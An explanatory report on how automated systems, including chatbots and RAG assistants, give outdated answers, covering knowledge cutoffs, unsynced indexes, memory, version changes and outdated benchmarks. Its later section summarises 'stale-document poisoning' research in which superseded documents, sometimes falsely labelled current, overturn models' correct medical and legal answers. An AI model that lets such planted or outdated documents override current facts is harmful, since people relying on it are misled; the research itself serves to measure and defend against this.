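# Over-reliance on automated systems with outdated knowledge and untraceable updates

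## What stale knowledge, untraceable updates and over-reliance are

Automated systems answer questions and make decisions using facts, rules and records that somebody entered, or that a model learned in training, at some earlier date. This stored knowledge often isn't updated as the world changes. When the people who run a system update only part of it and keep no usable record of what they did, the system can give a confident answer based on a fact that stopped being true months before, with nothing to warn whoever acts on it. This problem affects chatbots as well as older, simpler software, such as the programs that decide who qualifies for a public benefit.

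Suppose a state agency's website has a chat assistant that tells people whether they qualify for SNAP, the main food-aid programme in the United States. The assistant takes its explanations from the agency's web pages and its yes-or-no decisions from a table of income limits. On October 1, 2026, the limits go up. Someone on the web team updates the page that morning, but nobody updates the table, which a contractor maintains. On October 5, a father asks whether his family of four qualifies. They have $2,700 a month after deductions and meet every other condition. The assistant compares $2,700 with the old limit in the table and tells him they don't qualify, so he doesn't apply.

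The agency and the father are invented, but the limits are real. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Income Eligibility Standards* gives the limit for a family of four in most of the country as $2,680 a month after deductions, through September 30, 2026. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memo to state agencies, set the limit at $2,750 from October 1. The father's family has an income between the two limits.

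The figure in the contractor's table is *stale knowledge*, stored information that was once correct but that something newer has superseded. Its *validity period*, the span of time during which a fact, rule or document applies, has ended. The agency's edit to the web page was a *partial update*, a change to one component while others that copy it or depend on it keep the old content. Dependent information is harder to handle than copies. The USDA memo also raised the cap on the deduction for housing costs, to $769 a month, and the assistant needs that cap to work out what a family has left after deductions. An agency that updated the limit but not the cap would still turn some families away. *STALE* (2026), a test of AI assistants with long-term memory, uses the term "cascading invalidation" to mean that a change to one fact should invalidate the others that depended on it.

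Suppose the father complains, and a supervisor wants to know what went wrong. She needs *traceability*, the ability to establish which versions of the model, rules, data and instructions produced an output, and who changed them when. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse what a system produced and respond to inquiries about it. The simplest tool is a *change log*, a dated record of each change, its author and the reason for it. If the contractor's log has no entry for the income table since October 2025, the supervisor can explain the error within a minute. If nobody kept a log, she has a web page with the right number and a transcript with the wrong answer, and she can't tell whether the table, the search function or the model caused the error.

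*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's wrong output when a reasonable check would have revealed the error. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, uses a similar definition and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Over-reliance is a behavior, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates it from trust, which is an attitude. The paper also treats over-reliance as usually unintended. One common explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, which includes failing to act when the system gives no warning.

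The father is a borderline case of over-reliance. He could easily have found the right figure on a public page, but he had no reason to suspect that it differed from the assistant's answer, so it is somewhat hard to argue that he should have checked. A caseworker who repeated the assistant's answer to him without opening the page would be a clearer case, since knowing the current limits is part of a caseworker's job.

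### Where a system's knowledge lives

The invented assistant had two stores of knowledge that mattered, but a real one can have seven, with different owners who update them at different rates.

The *trained weights* of a language model are numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not change them. Changing them requires retraining, so users of most commercial systems have to wait for the developer to release a new model. New releases can come quickly. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of its Opus model ten weeks apart in early 2026, according to the dates in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). A new release does not change the older model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain nothing. The *effective cutoff*, the date up to which a model knows a subject well, may be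 earlier. Developers sometimes publish a rough version of both dates. In spring 2026 Anthropic listed one model with training data up to January 2026 and "reliable" knowledge only up to August 2025.

*Retrieved documents* are the usual way around old weights. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search finds documents relevant to the question, and the language model answers from them. The main attraction, mentioned in the glossary entry *retrieval-augmented generation* from NIST, the US standards institute, is that operators can change the information the system draws on without retraining anything. But the search usually runs over an index, a processed copy of the documents that doesn't update automatically when the originals change. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, instructs customers of its RAG service to sync the index each time they add, modify or remove a file. Customers had to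 start every sync by hand or build their own scheduler until AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026) introduced daily, weekly and monthly schedules. If a monthly sync runs on the 20th, a page that the agency edits on October 1 doesn't reach the assistant until October 20, even when every part of the system works as designed.

*Hand-written rules*, such as the benefits table, change when somebody translates a new policy into code. Hospitals depend on the same kind of rule in *clinical decision support*, software that applies medical rules to patient records and issues alerts or advice. In American benefits offices, a policy team, a technology team or an outside vendor may do the translating, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. One state practitioner quoted there described updating the code in older systems as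 "a scramble". The policies are in long PDFs spread across different websites. No US agency made its eligibility code open source at the time, so outsiders could not look up which year's limits a program was using.

*Databases* hold records about particular people, places and things. Clerks and programs update some of them every second and others once a year. A record can be out of date even when everyone follows the rules. For example, USDA sets a $150 threshold for the income changes that certain SNAP households must report, so the figure on file may not reflect a smaller change.

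*Agent memory* consists of notes that an AI system keeps between sessions and consults later. The system writes most of these notes itself. Claude saves notes during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete them, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Deleting the conversation does not delete the notes made from it. On plans for organisations, Anthropic does not log the edits that individual members make to their notes. ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the chats they came from are deleted. The list of sources under a reply can help a user find the memory behind it, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the list may leave out some of what shaped the reply.

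*Caches* are temporary copies that software keeps to avoid fetching the same thing twice. They refresh on a timer, and engineers who work on them use "stale" in a different sense from the one above. *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines a copy as "fresh" while its age is below its assigned lifetime and "stale" after that, whether or not its content is still true. The server that issued the page normally sets the lifetime by guessing when the page will next change. If the agency's server had given its page on income limits a lifetime of a week on September 29, a cached copy would have counted as fresh on October 5 even though it had the wrong number. A copy of the agency's postal address could be stale and still be correct.

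The *standing instructions*, or system prompt, come last. They are text that the operator places in front of every conversation. Providers use them, among other things, to make up for outdated or missing information in the weights. The instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 included a sentence stating who the current US president was and when he took office, because without it, as Willison explains, the model would deny that he was president. Anthropic dropped the sentence for the next version, whose training data were recent enough. A later addition, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, described a suspension of two Anthropic models that June and stated that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company revises the text "periodically", that the revisions don't apply to customers who build on the model directly, and that it publishes only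 one of the versions in use. The same weights can therefore give a current answer in Anthropic's own app and an outdated one in another company's product.

### Stale, fabricated and changed answers

The father can't see these stores, and all wrong answers look the same to him. Suppose he asks what the limit is. If the system replies $2,680, the answer is *stale*, because it was true only until September 30. If it replies $2,910, a figure from no year's table, the answer is *fabricated*, because it was never true. If he asks again a week later whether his family qualifies, and the no has become a yes, the answer is *changed*. Somebody altered the system in between, and he can't tell whether the rules changed, the agency corrected a mistake, or a new model introduced one.

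*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates stale answers from fabricated ones using a timeline of who held a post and when. A fact has "drifted" for a given model if the correct answer now differs from the correct answer at the end of its training data. A wrong answer about a drifted fact may be stale, naming a past holder, or it may name someone who appears nowhere on the timeline, which the paper calls confabulation. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, a model with training data up to September 2022 answered Wolf, although Shapiro was governor by then. Asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named a man who isn't on the club's timeline.

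On this definition, whether a stored item is stale depends on how it compares with the present state of the world. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), which deals with agent memory, also treats a note as stale when the current record withdraws what the note states, even though the link from the note to its original source is still accurate. Finding a stale item therefore requires comparing it with something newer, because neither the item nor its citation will show that it is out of date.

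Researchers disagree about whether to count stale answers as "hallucinations", the usual word for false statements by language models. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or with the text the user supplied. By their definition, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 is not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, because the answer is faithful to its training data and the Paris games came later.

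The distinction matters because stale answers and fabricated ones need different remedies. To reduce fabrication, Bang and colleagues recommend, among other things, that a model decline to answer when it is uncertain, though they observe that declining adds no knowledge. In the benefits case, an assistant that declines whenever it has no basis for a number would still return $2,680, because that number is in the table. Newer content, or a date on the old content, helps against stale answers, but newer content doesn't guarantee that the assistant won't fabricate a figure.

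Businesses usually reach a hosted model through an *endpoint*, the named address to which they send their requests. The provider can put a different model behind the same name, which can change the answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records such a change to the name `chat-latest` on June 24, 2026. Developers could read about it there, but a customer of a business built on `chat-latest` might have experienced it as a *silent update*, a change to a running system that its users are not told about. Customers who want to avoid surprises can use *version pinning*, which keeps a system on one named version even when a newer one is released. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind a given ID will stay the same for as long as the ID exists, though the promise doesn't cover the convenience aliases that the company accepts for some earlier models. A pinned model's weights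 never get newer, so a customer who pins a version to avoid changed answers may get more stale ones.

### From a changed fact to a harmed person

The father's case has five steps. A fact changes when USDA raises the limit. Someone fails to update a component that holds the old fact. No record shows the omission, so nobody at the agency notices it. Nothing in the answer shows that its information is out of date, and a person relies on it.

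Harm of this kind needs all five links, so a remedy can break any one of them. Rule-makers can't stop facts from changing, but they can weaken the first link by giving notice, and USDA dated its memo August 21, nearly six weeks before the new limits took effect. The agency could have fed the web page and the assistant from a single table, so that one edit updated both. A log with a named owner for each component could have shown, on October 2, that the contractor hadn't updated the limits in a year. The assistant's reply could have included the words "limits valid through September 30, 2026", and a father reading that in October would probably have looked further. Even without that date, he could have checked the web page.

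Some of these breaks are more dependable than others. The single table works even if nobody is paying attention, but the log works only if somebody reads it and then fixes the table, and the expiry date works only if the father notices it. Different people also control different links. The contractor controls the table, the agency controls the page, and a software vendor decides what a reply looks like. The father has only his own judgment, and less information than any of them.

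## How a trained model's knowledge ages without showing in its answers

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. If thousands of pages call Tom Wolf the governor of Pennsylvania, the model comes to answer "Wolf" when someone asks who governs the state. The weights are fixed once training ends, so they don't change when Wolf leaves office.

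Developers could in principle keep training the same model on new text, but they seldom do. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that further training can be impractical for large models and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model learned before.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Suppose a developer advertises a 2023 cutoff for a model, but most of the tax material in its training data dates from 2022. Someone who asks the model for tax advice gets the 2022 rules. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example and introduced the distinction between a model's reported cutoff and its effective cutoff. A model can have a different effective cutoff for each subject or source.

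To find a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted each version, using perplexity, which is lower when the prediction is better. A model's effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, were best at predicting versions of Wikipedia from that month, as expected. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting versions from the middle of 2019, nearly four years earlier.

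Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. First, new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a 2023 crawl picks up many pages that copied a Wikipedia article years before. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Second, the software that removes duplicates misses near-copies, which may differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Many copies of an article's old versions therefore stay in the data, while the official new copy typically appears once.

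Removing duplicates more thoroughly doesn't necessarily make a model's knowledge more current. The Pile's developers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier, because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

They found no such gap for *New York Times* articles, where the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. Newspapers mostly leave articles unchanged after publication, so few old versions exist alongside the current one. The problem seems to be worst for texts that people keep revising, such as laws, official guidance and price lists. People also tend to ask about these when a wrong answer would harm them.

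Measuring perplexity requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which many companies do not reveal. Pęzik and colleagues tested models using only their answers. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then chose by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Each model answered all of them and was allowed to write "I don't know". Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average grade dropped abruptly.

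| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Drops found by Pęzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
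| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The middle column shows that asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years earlier than the one its answers indicated. Its developer's date was closer but still ten months too late.

Many models have two drops, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest could correspond to different phases of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. This explanation may be right for some models, but eleven models from nine companies have their first drop on February 19 or 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within a week of each other, so the cause is probably something the models share, such as the web data or the questions themselves. The later drops vary from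 model to model and are better evidence.

The models also differed in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their last drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent of these questions, but the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 percent and guessed at the rest. A high refusal rate is only partly reassuring, because these questions are about new events, on which a model has no stored information. When a fact has been replaced, the model still has the old answer stored. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. It relied on older, less protective American thresholds, expressed no doubt, and did not mention that the European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024.

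### The arithmetic of ageing

Whether a cutoff 18 months ago matters depends on how often the relevant facts change. The usual way to calculate this comes from research on keeping copies of databases and web pages up to date, particularly Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (1999). They checked their analysis against more than four months of data from 270 websites.

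Suppose that a fact changes *r* times a year on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of a change in any one of them is about *rt/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rt*). The chance that a stored copy of the fact is stale after *t* years is therefore

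1 − exp(−*rt*).

If an office changes hands every two years on average (*r* = 0.5) and a model's effective cutoff was 18 months ago (*t* = 1.5), then *rt* = 0.75 and exp(−0.75) is about 0.47. The chance that the model names a former holder is therefore about 53 percent.

If somebody refreshes the copy every *I* years, it is certain to be right just after each refresh and gets less reliable until the next. Averaging exp(−*rt*) over the whole interval gives the average freshness, the share of the time that the copy is correct:

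(1 − exp(−*rI*)) / (*rI*).

For the same office and a yearly refresh, this is about 79 percent. Refreshing every six months raises it to 88 percent.

These numbers overstate how current language models are. Refreshing a database copy brings it fully up to date, but a new model's knowledge is already some months old at release, because training and testing take time. A delay of *L* years between the effective cutoff and the release multiplies the average freshness by exp(−*rL*), so a six-month delay lowers the 79 percent to 61. Even with a new model every day, average freshness could not exceed exp(−*rL*), which is 78 percent for that delay. GPT-OSS-120B came out 23 months after the drop that Pęzik and colleagues found, so on its release day the chance that it had the wrong holder for such an office was already about 62 percent.

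The weak point is the assumption that pages change at a constant rate. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes this as still the most standard assumption in research on web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. There has long been evidence against it. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a large study which found that people modify most web pages during American working hours, so changes come in clusters.

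The assumption fails completely for official figures that change on a schedule, such as the food-aid limits in the invented benefits case, which change every October 1. For a figure stored on that date, the formula with *r* = 1 gives a 39 percent chance of being stale after six months and 63 percent after a year. The real chance is close to zero through September 30 and close to 100 percent the next day, so the scheduled update date is a much better guide than the formula.

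Averages over a mixture of facts are also misleading. If half of a model's facts never change and the other half change once a year on average, the average rate is again 0.5. That rate implies that 53 percent of the facts are stale after 18 months, but only 39 percent are, all of them in the half that changes. The formulas show roughly how fast a particular kind of fact ages, but not which individual answers have gone wrong.

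### Whether the model contains a warning sign

Many methods for catching false answers rely on signs of uncertainty in the model's output. Some measure entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Others sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. An outdated answer can pass both tests, since the model learned it from real text and may well repeat it every time.

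Elbadry and colleagues, who distinguish stale answers from fabricated ones, argue that such methods must fail. They asked six models, whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024, 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The facts covered who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation, or owns a company or product. They used dated records from the Wikidata database to sort the answers into five main states.

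| State | Has the fact changed since the model's cutoff? | The model's answer | Example from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Bank of England chair in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone already replaced by the cutoff | Coach of PSG in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
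| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the timeline | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

Stale recall and obsolete-current answers are both stale in the sense used so far. The PSG answer is the stranger of the two because it was already out of date when the training data ended. One would expect this kind of mistake if old pages outnumber new ones, as Cheng and colleagues found.

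The researchers then trained a *linear probe* for each model. As a model begins its answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and the probe is a weighted sum of the numbers from one layer. The researchers chose the weights to make the sum high for facts that had changed since the cutoff and low for the others, then tested the probe on facts they had not used to choose the weights.

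The results are *AUROC* scores. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on uncertainty or on signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 over the six models, hardly better than guessing.

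The first version of the probe had scored even higher, at 0.94 or more, because of a confound. A fact can only have changed since the cutoff if the question is about a later year, so the probe could do well by reading the year in the question. To remove most of this confound, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff. The scores fell by 0.07 on average, and the best-performing layer changed for five of the six models.

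They also compared pairs of models with different cutoffs, asking both models the same questions about facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The probe on the older model nearly always gave the higher score, with a probability between 0.975 and 0.998 in the twelve pairs. Since the questions were the same, the researchers conclude that the probe must be reading the state of the model's knowledge.

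That conclusion is too strong. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, using labels based on that model's cutoff. If one probe learned to treat 2023 as a late year and the other as an early one, they would give different results for the same question even if both used only the date. Restricting the test to later years makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

It is also unclear what the probe detects, since a model with training data up to September 2022 contains no record of something that happened in 2024. At best, the probe finds something that tends to go with change, such as frequent turnover in the post or the existence of several possible holders. One of the paper's experiments suggests this. Artificially strengthening a related signal inside the models made the outdated name less likely, but it caused a similar shift for other kinds of answers. The researchers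 took this to mean that the signal represents competition between possible holders, not staleness as such. Removing the signal changed none of the 300 answers tested on Llama-2, so that model doesn't seem to use it when answering.

The claim that uncertainty methods cannot detect change "by construction" rests on geometric evidence that is weaker than it sounds. The direction that the drift probe reads inside the model is almost at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, and removing those two hardly affected the probe. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are also almost at right angles.

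On average, the models were somewhat more uncertain about their stale answers than about their correct ones. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. One uncertainty method reached 0.75 on the smallest model. The scores near 0.5 are for a different task, separating changed facts from unchanged ones. Wrong answers about unchanged facts were the largest category for every model, at 46 to 76 percent of all answers. A method that flags uncertain answers would flag many of those too, which probably explains why these methods did so badly at detecting changed facts.

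Still, the signal is too weak to be much use for detecting stale answers. A threshold that flagged only high-entropy answers missed 55 percent of the stale recalls, and 31 percent had lower entropy than a typical correct answer. Uncertainty seems to be an unreliable guide to staleness in these models, though apparently nobody has shown that this must be true of all models. The six tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and all the facts were ones where one name replaces another. The results may differ for gradual changes, such as shifts in medical opinion.

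Even if the probe works on larger models, only someone with access to a model's internal numbers can use it. A company could build one into its own service, but its customers couldn't use one themselves because they see only the text of the answers.

### Tests of assistants that people use

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Open Data Institute in London, is the largest recent test of answers about public services. The full collection has 22,000 questions. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of the British government's website, gov.uk. The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on 500.

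Software split each answer into claims and checked which of them the reference answer supported. The score combines the share of supported claims with how much of the reference answer they cover, and 1 is perfect. Without sample answers to imitate, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. The medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, so a typical answer scored well and a minority scored very badly. The models almost never declined to answer. The highest measured refusal rate was 1.4 percent, and some of the apparent refusals were probably ordinary answers, because the software that counted refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of ordinary answers.

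The study doesn't show how many of the errors were outdated, because it counts all unsupported claims the same way, whether they were true last year or never true. The errors highlighted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* don't look like old rules. For example, Llama 3.1 8B stated that a parent needs a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. To separate the two kinds of error, someone would need a second set of reference answers made from archived versions of the same pages. An answer that matched the archived page but not the current one would be outdated.

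Journalists have found outdated answers in AI products with web access. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 20 percent had major accuracy problems, a figure that includes both outdated information and invented details. One answer to DW's own questions named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over.

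Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports on a July 2026 test in which 15 assistants, on their normal consumer settings, answered 50 questions in German and in English. The correct answer had recently changed for 44 of the questions, and the other six were controls whose answers had not changed. Of the 1,500 answers, 242 were outdated or wrong, all of them about changed facts. That is about 18 percent of the 1,320 answers about changed facts.

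Some of the errors were clearly outdated facts. Mistral said Germany's national rail and bus pass cost €49 in 2026, which was the 2024 price, when it actually cost €63. Qwen, answering in German, called the iPhone 16 the current model "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 had come out, so a current date in an answer doesn't guarantee that the information is current. Perplexity made a different kind of error, giving a figure for the German tax allowance that matched neither 2026 nor 2025.

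This test deserves some caution because it appeared as advice for marketers, and the one person who marked the answers calls the counts "directional". The questions also cover a selection of facts that had changed, so 18 percent is not the error rate for questions in general. The perfect score on the controls is less impressive than the article suggests, since a system that had learned nothing new for years would also get them all right. Still, the assistants that answered every control correctly often gave an old answer when a fact had changed, and this main result is plausible and hard to explain away.

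Claude made no errors in 100 answers, ChatGPT made 8, Google's AI Mode 20, Perplexity 21 and Copilot 52. The article's explanation for the differences is that assistants that searched the web for every question stayed current, and those that relied on stored knowledge did not. That explanation can't be complete, because Copilot visibly ran searches and still made the most errors.

Search often fixes the basic problem by giving the model newer text. But the assistant first has to run a search, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date. The question about lead in the blood, for example, mentions no year and sounds like settled medicine. The search then has to find the right page, because an old one can mislead the model as badly as old weights. The language of the question can also matter. ChatGPT gave the current German restaurant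 tax rate when asked in German and the old rate when asked in English.

### When the answer key is out of date

Developers measure factual accuracy with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with fixed answers. Those answers also go out of date. *SelfAware*, a benchmark from 2023, includes the question of which country has the most people. The listed answer is China, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit.

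Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the answer keys of five popular benchmarks against answers found on the web in July 2025, looking only at time-sensitive questions, whose correct answers can change. Depending on the benchmark, the answer key was out of date for 24 to 64 percent of these questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because of an outdated key on 17 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions.

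The 64 percent figure is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't fit the paper's other figures. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answer on 78 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If the answer key were out of date for 64 percent of them, the model would have been marked wrong for a current answer on at least 42 percent (78 + 64 − 100), but the paper reports 17 percent. For the other four benchmarks, the reported share of outdated answers is 24 to 37 percent. Some of that is error too, since the web search found the right answer in only about 90 percent of the cases that people checked.

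Time-sensitive questions are also only 2 to 20 percent of each benchmark, so outdated answer keys affect roughly 1 to 7 percent of all questions in the benchmarks other than BoolQ. That hardly matters when one model scores 60 and another 80, but it matters more when the best models are within a few points of each other. It matters most to anyone who wants to know how current a model is, because on these questions a model that has learned nothing since the key was written scores better than one with newer knowledge.

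TriviaQA's answer key went out of date for 37 percent of the time-sensitive questions in eight years. By the ageing formula, that implies about 0.06 changes per question per year, so half of these answers would take more than a decade to go stale. A benchmark can therefore contain many questions that count as time-sensitive and still be a poor guide to facts that change much faster, such as prices, office-holders and benefit rules.

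Majithia and colleagues expect their own reference answers to become outdated too, since gov.uk changes constantly, and they plan to issue regular updates. Putting a date in the question can also avoid this problem. The answer to "Who governs Pennsylvania?" changes with elections, but the answer to "Who governed Pennsylvania in June 2022?" will always be Tom Wolf.

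## How outdated documents and memories mislead a system that looks things up

The collection a RAG system searches often contains old pages as well as current ones, and the usual search methods are bad at telling them apart. Retrieving an old page can be worse than not searching, because the model may use the page's outdated answer instead of a correct one it learned in training.

### Where the age of a document gets lost

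Suppose the benefits agency replaces its contractor's table with a RAG system that searches all its web pages, and last year's page on income limits is still online. The system works in five steps:

1. *Store.* Software cuts each page into short passages. One passage gives the limit for a family of four as $2,680 and another gives it as $2,750. If the year appears only in the page's heading, the cut may separate it from the number.
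2. *Index.* An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. *Match.* The embedding model turns the father's question into a vector *q*, and the software compares it with the vector *d* of each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common.
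4. *Rank.* The system keeps the passages with the highest scores. Sometimes a second model, a *re-ranker*, puts them in a new order.
5. *Read.* A language model, the *reader*, receives the question and the passages and writes the answer.

Cosine similarity has no term for time, so a date counts only as another word in the passage. *TEMPS* (2026) traces the problem to the models behind this kind of search, which were not trained to distinguish between times. The father's question matches both passages about equally well because the passages differ in only one number.

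Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the similarity of 98 pairs of short facts. Pairs that contradicted each other averaged 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.80 for pairs that stated the same fact in different words. This can happen because changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters a sentence less than rewording it does. The sample is small (22 contradictions), and Yadav, whose company develops a memory system, draws a stronger conclusion than the data allow. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.59 for separating contradictions from duplicates, but that figure is for separating duplicates from all other pairs, including unrelated facts. The averages still show that a similarity score is a poor way to spot a replaced fact.

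Older search methods, which count the words a document shares with the question, have the same weakness. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a collection that held both current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. The top five results included a current version for 87 percent of the questions and an outdated one for 88 percent.

### When an old document overturns a correct answer

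The reader could still answer correctly by disregarding the old passage. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how often this happens. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each reversal has a question, the current and superseded answers, and a short document supporting each answer.

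A model first answers each question without any document. It then retries the questions it got right, this time with an outdated document. The *poisoning rate* is the share of those retried questions that it no longer answers correctly, which leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway.

One of the paper's examples of a reversal is the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which required federal courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, and judges now have to interpret such statutes themselves. Suppose a model correctly answers that courts no longer have to defer to the agency. A researcher then asks again, this time placing a line of documentation from 2015 that recommends deferring above the question. If the model now answers that courts must defer, the old line has poisoned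 its answer, even though the line is genuine and was correct in 2015.

On the medical questions, the outdated document overturned 37 percent of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 30 percent of those from Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models. These prompts included the document's year but no instruction to trust it. When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75 and 66 percent. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

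The higher rates may not show a failure, since a model that follows the document is doing what the prompt asked. But operators have a good reason to give that instruction, since they want to stop the model from relying on outdated knowledge in its weights. The lower rates are better evidence of a weakness in the models. Falsely labeling the old document "most current", without any instruction to follow it, raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 percent, but Llama's only from 30 to 34.

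Larger models were not consistently safer. With the strong instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers. GPT-5.5, a far more capable OpenAI model from April 2026, lost 74 of 83, apparently with the same instruction. Most of the models did worst in medicine. GPT-5.5 lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy combined, though these samples are small.

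Under the same instruction, current documents corrected 97 to 100 percent of the medical answers that six open models had got wrong on their own, and didn't make any correct answer wrong. Without documents, the 12 models in a related test got only 61 to 90 percent of recent medical reversals right. Turning retrieval off in response to poisoning would therefore be a mistake.

The test is harsher than ordinary use because the models saw only a single line stating a recommendation, while a real page may contain other hints about its age. It is also simpler, because the models saw one document at a time and a real search usually returns several.

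An outdated document can mislead a model even if the model can recognise that it is old. When asked in a separate prompt about the status of each medical document, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed to follow the document, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers.

### Dates and validity periods

The poisoning test compares documents with different content. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old recommendation stopped applying. They changed only the date of the question, keeping its wording, the old document and the two possible answers the same. In the *Chevron* example, the 2015 line supports the right answer when the question is dated March 2023 and the wrong answer when it is dated March 2025.

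The researchers measured how much the models adapted with an *applicability gap*:

*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(superseded),

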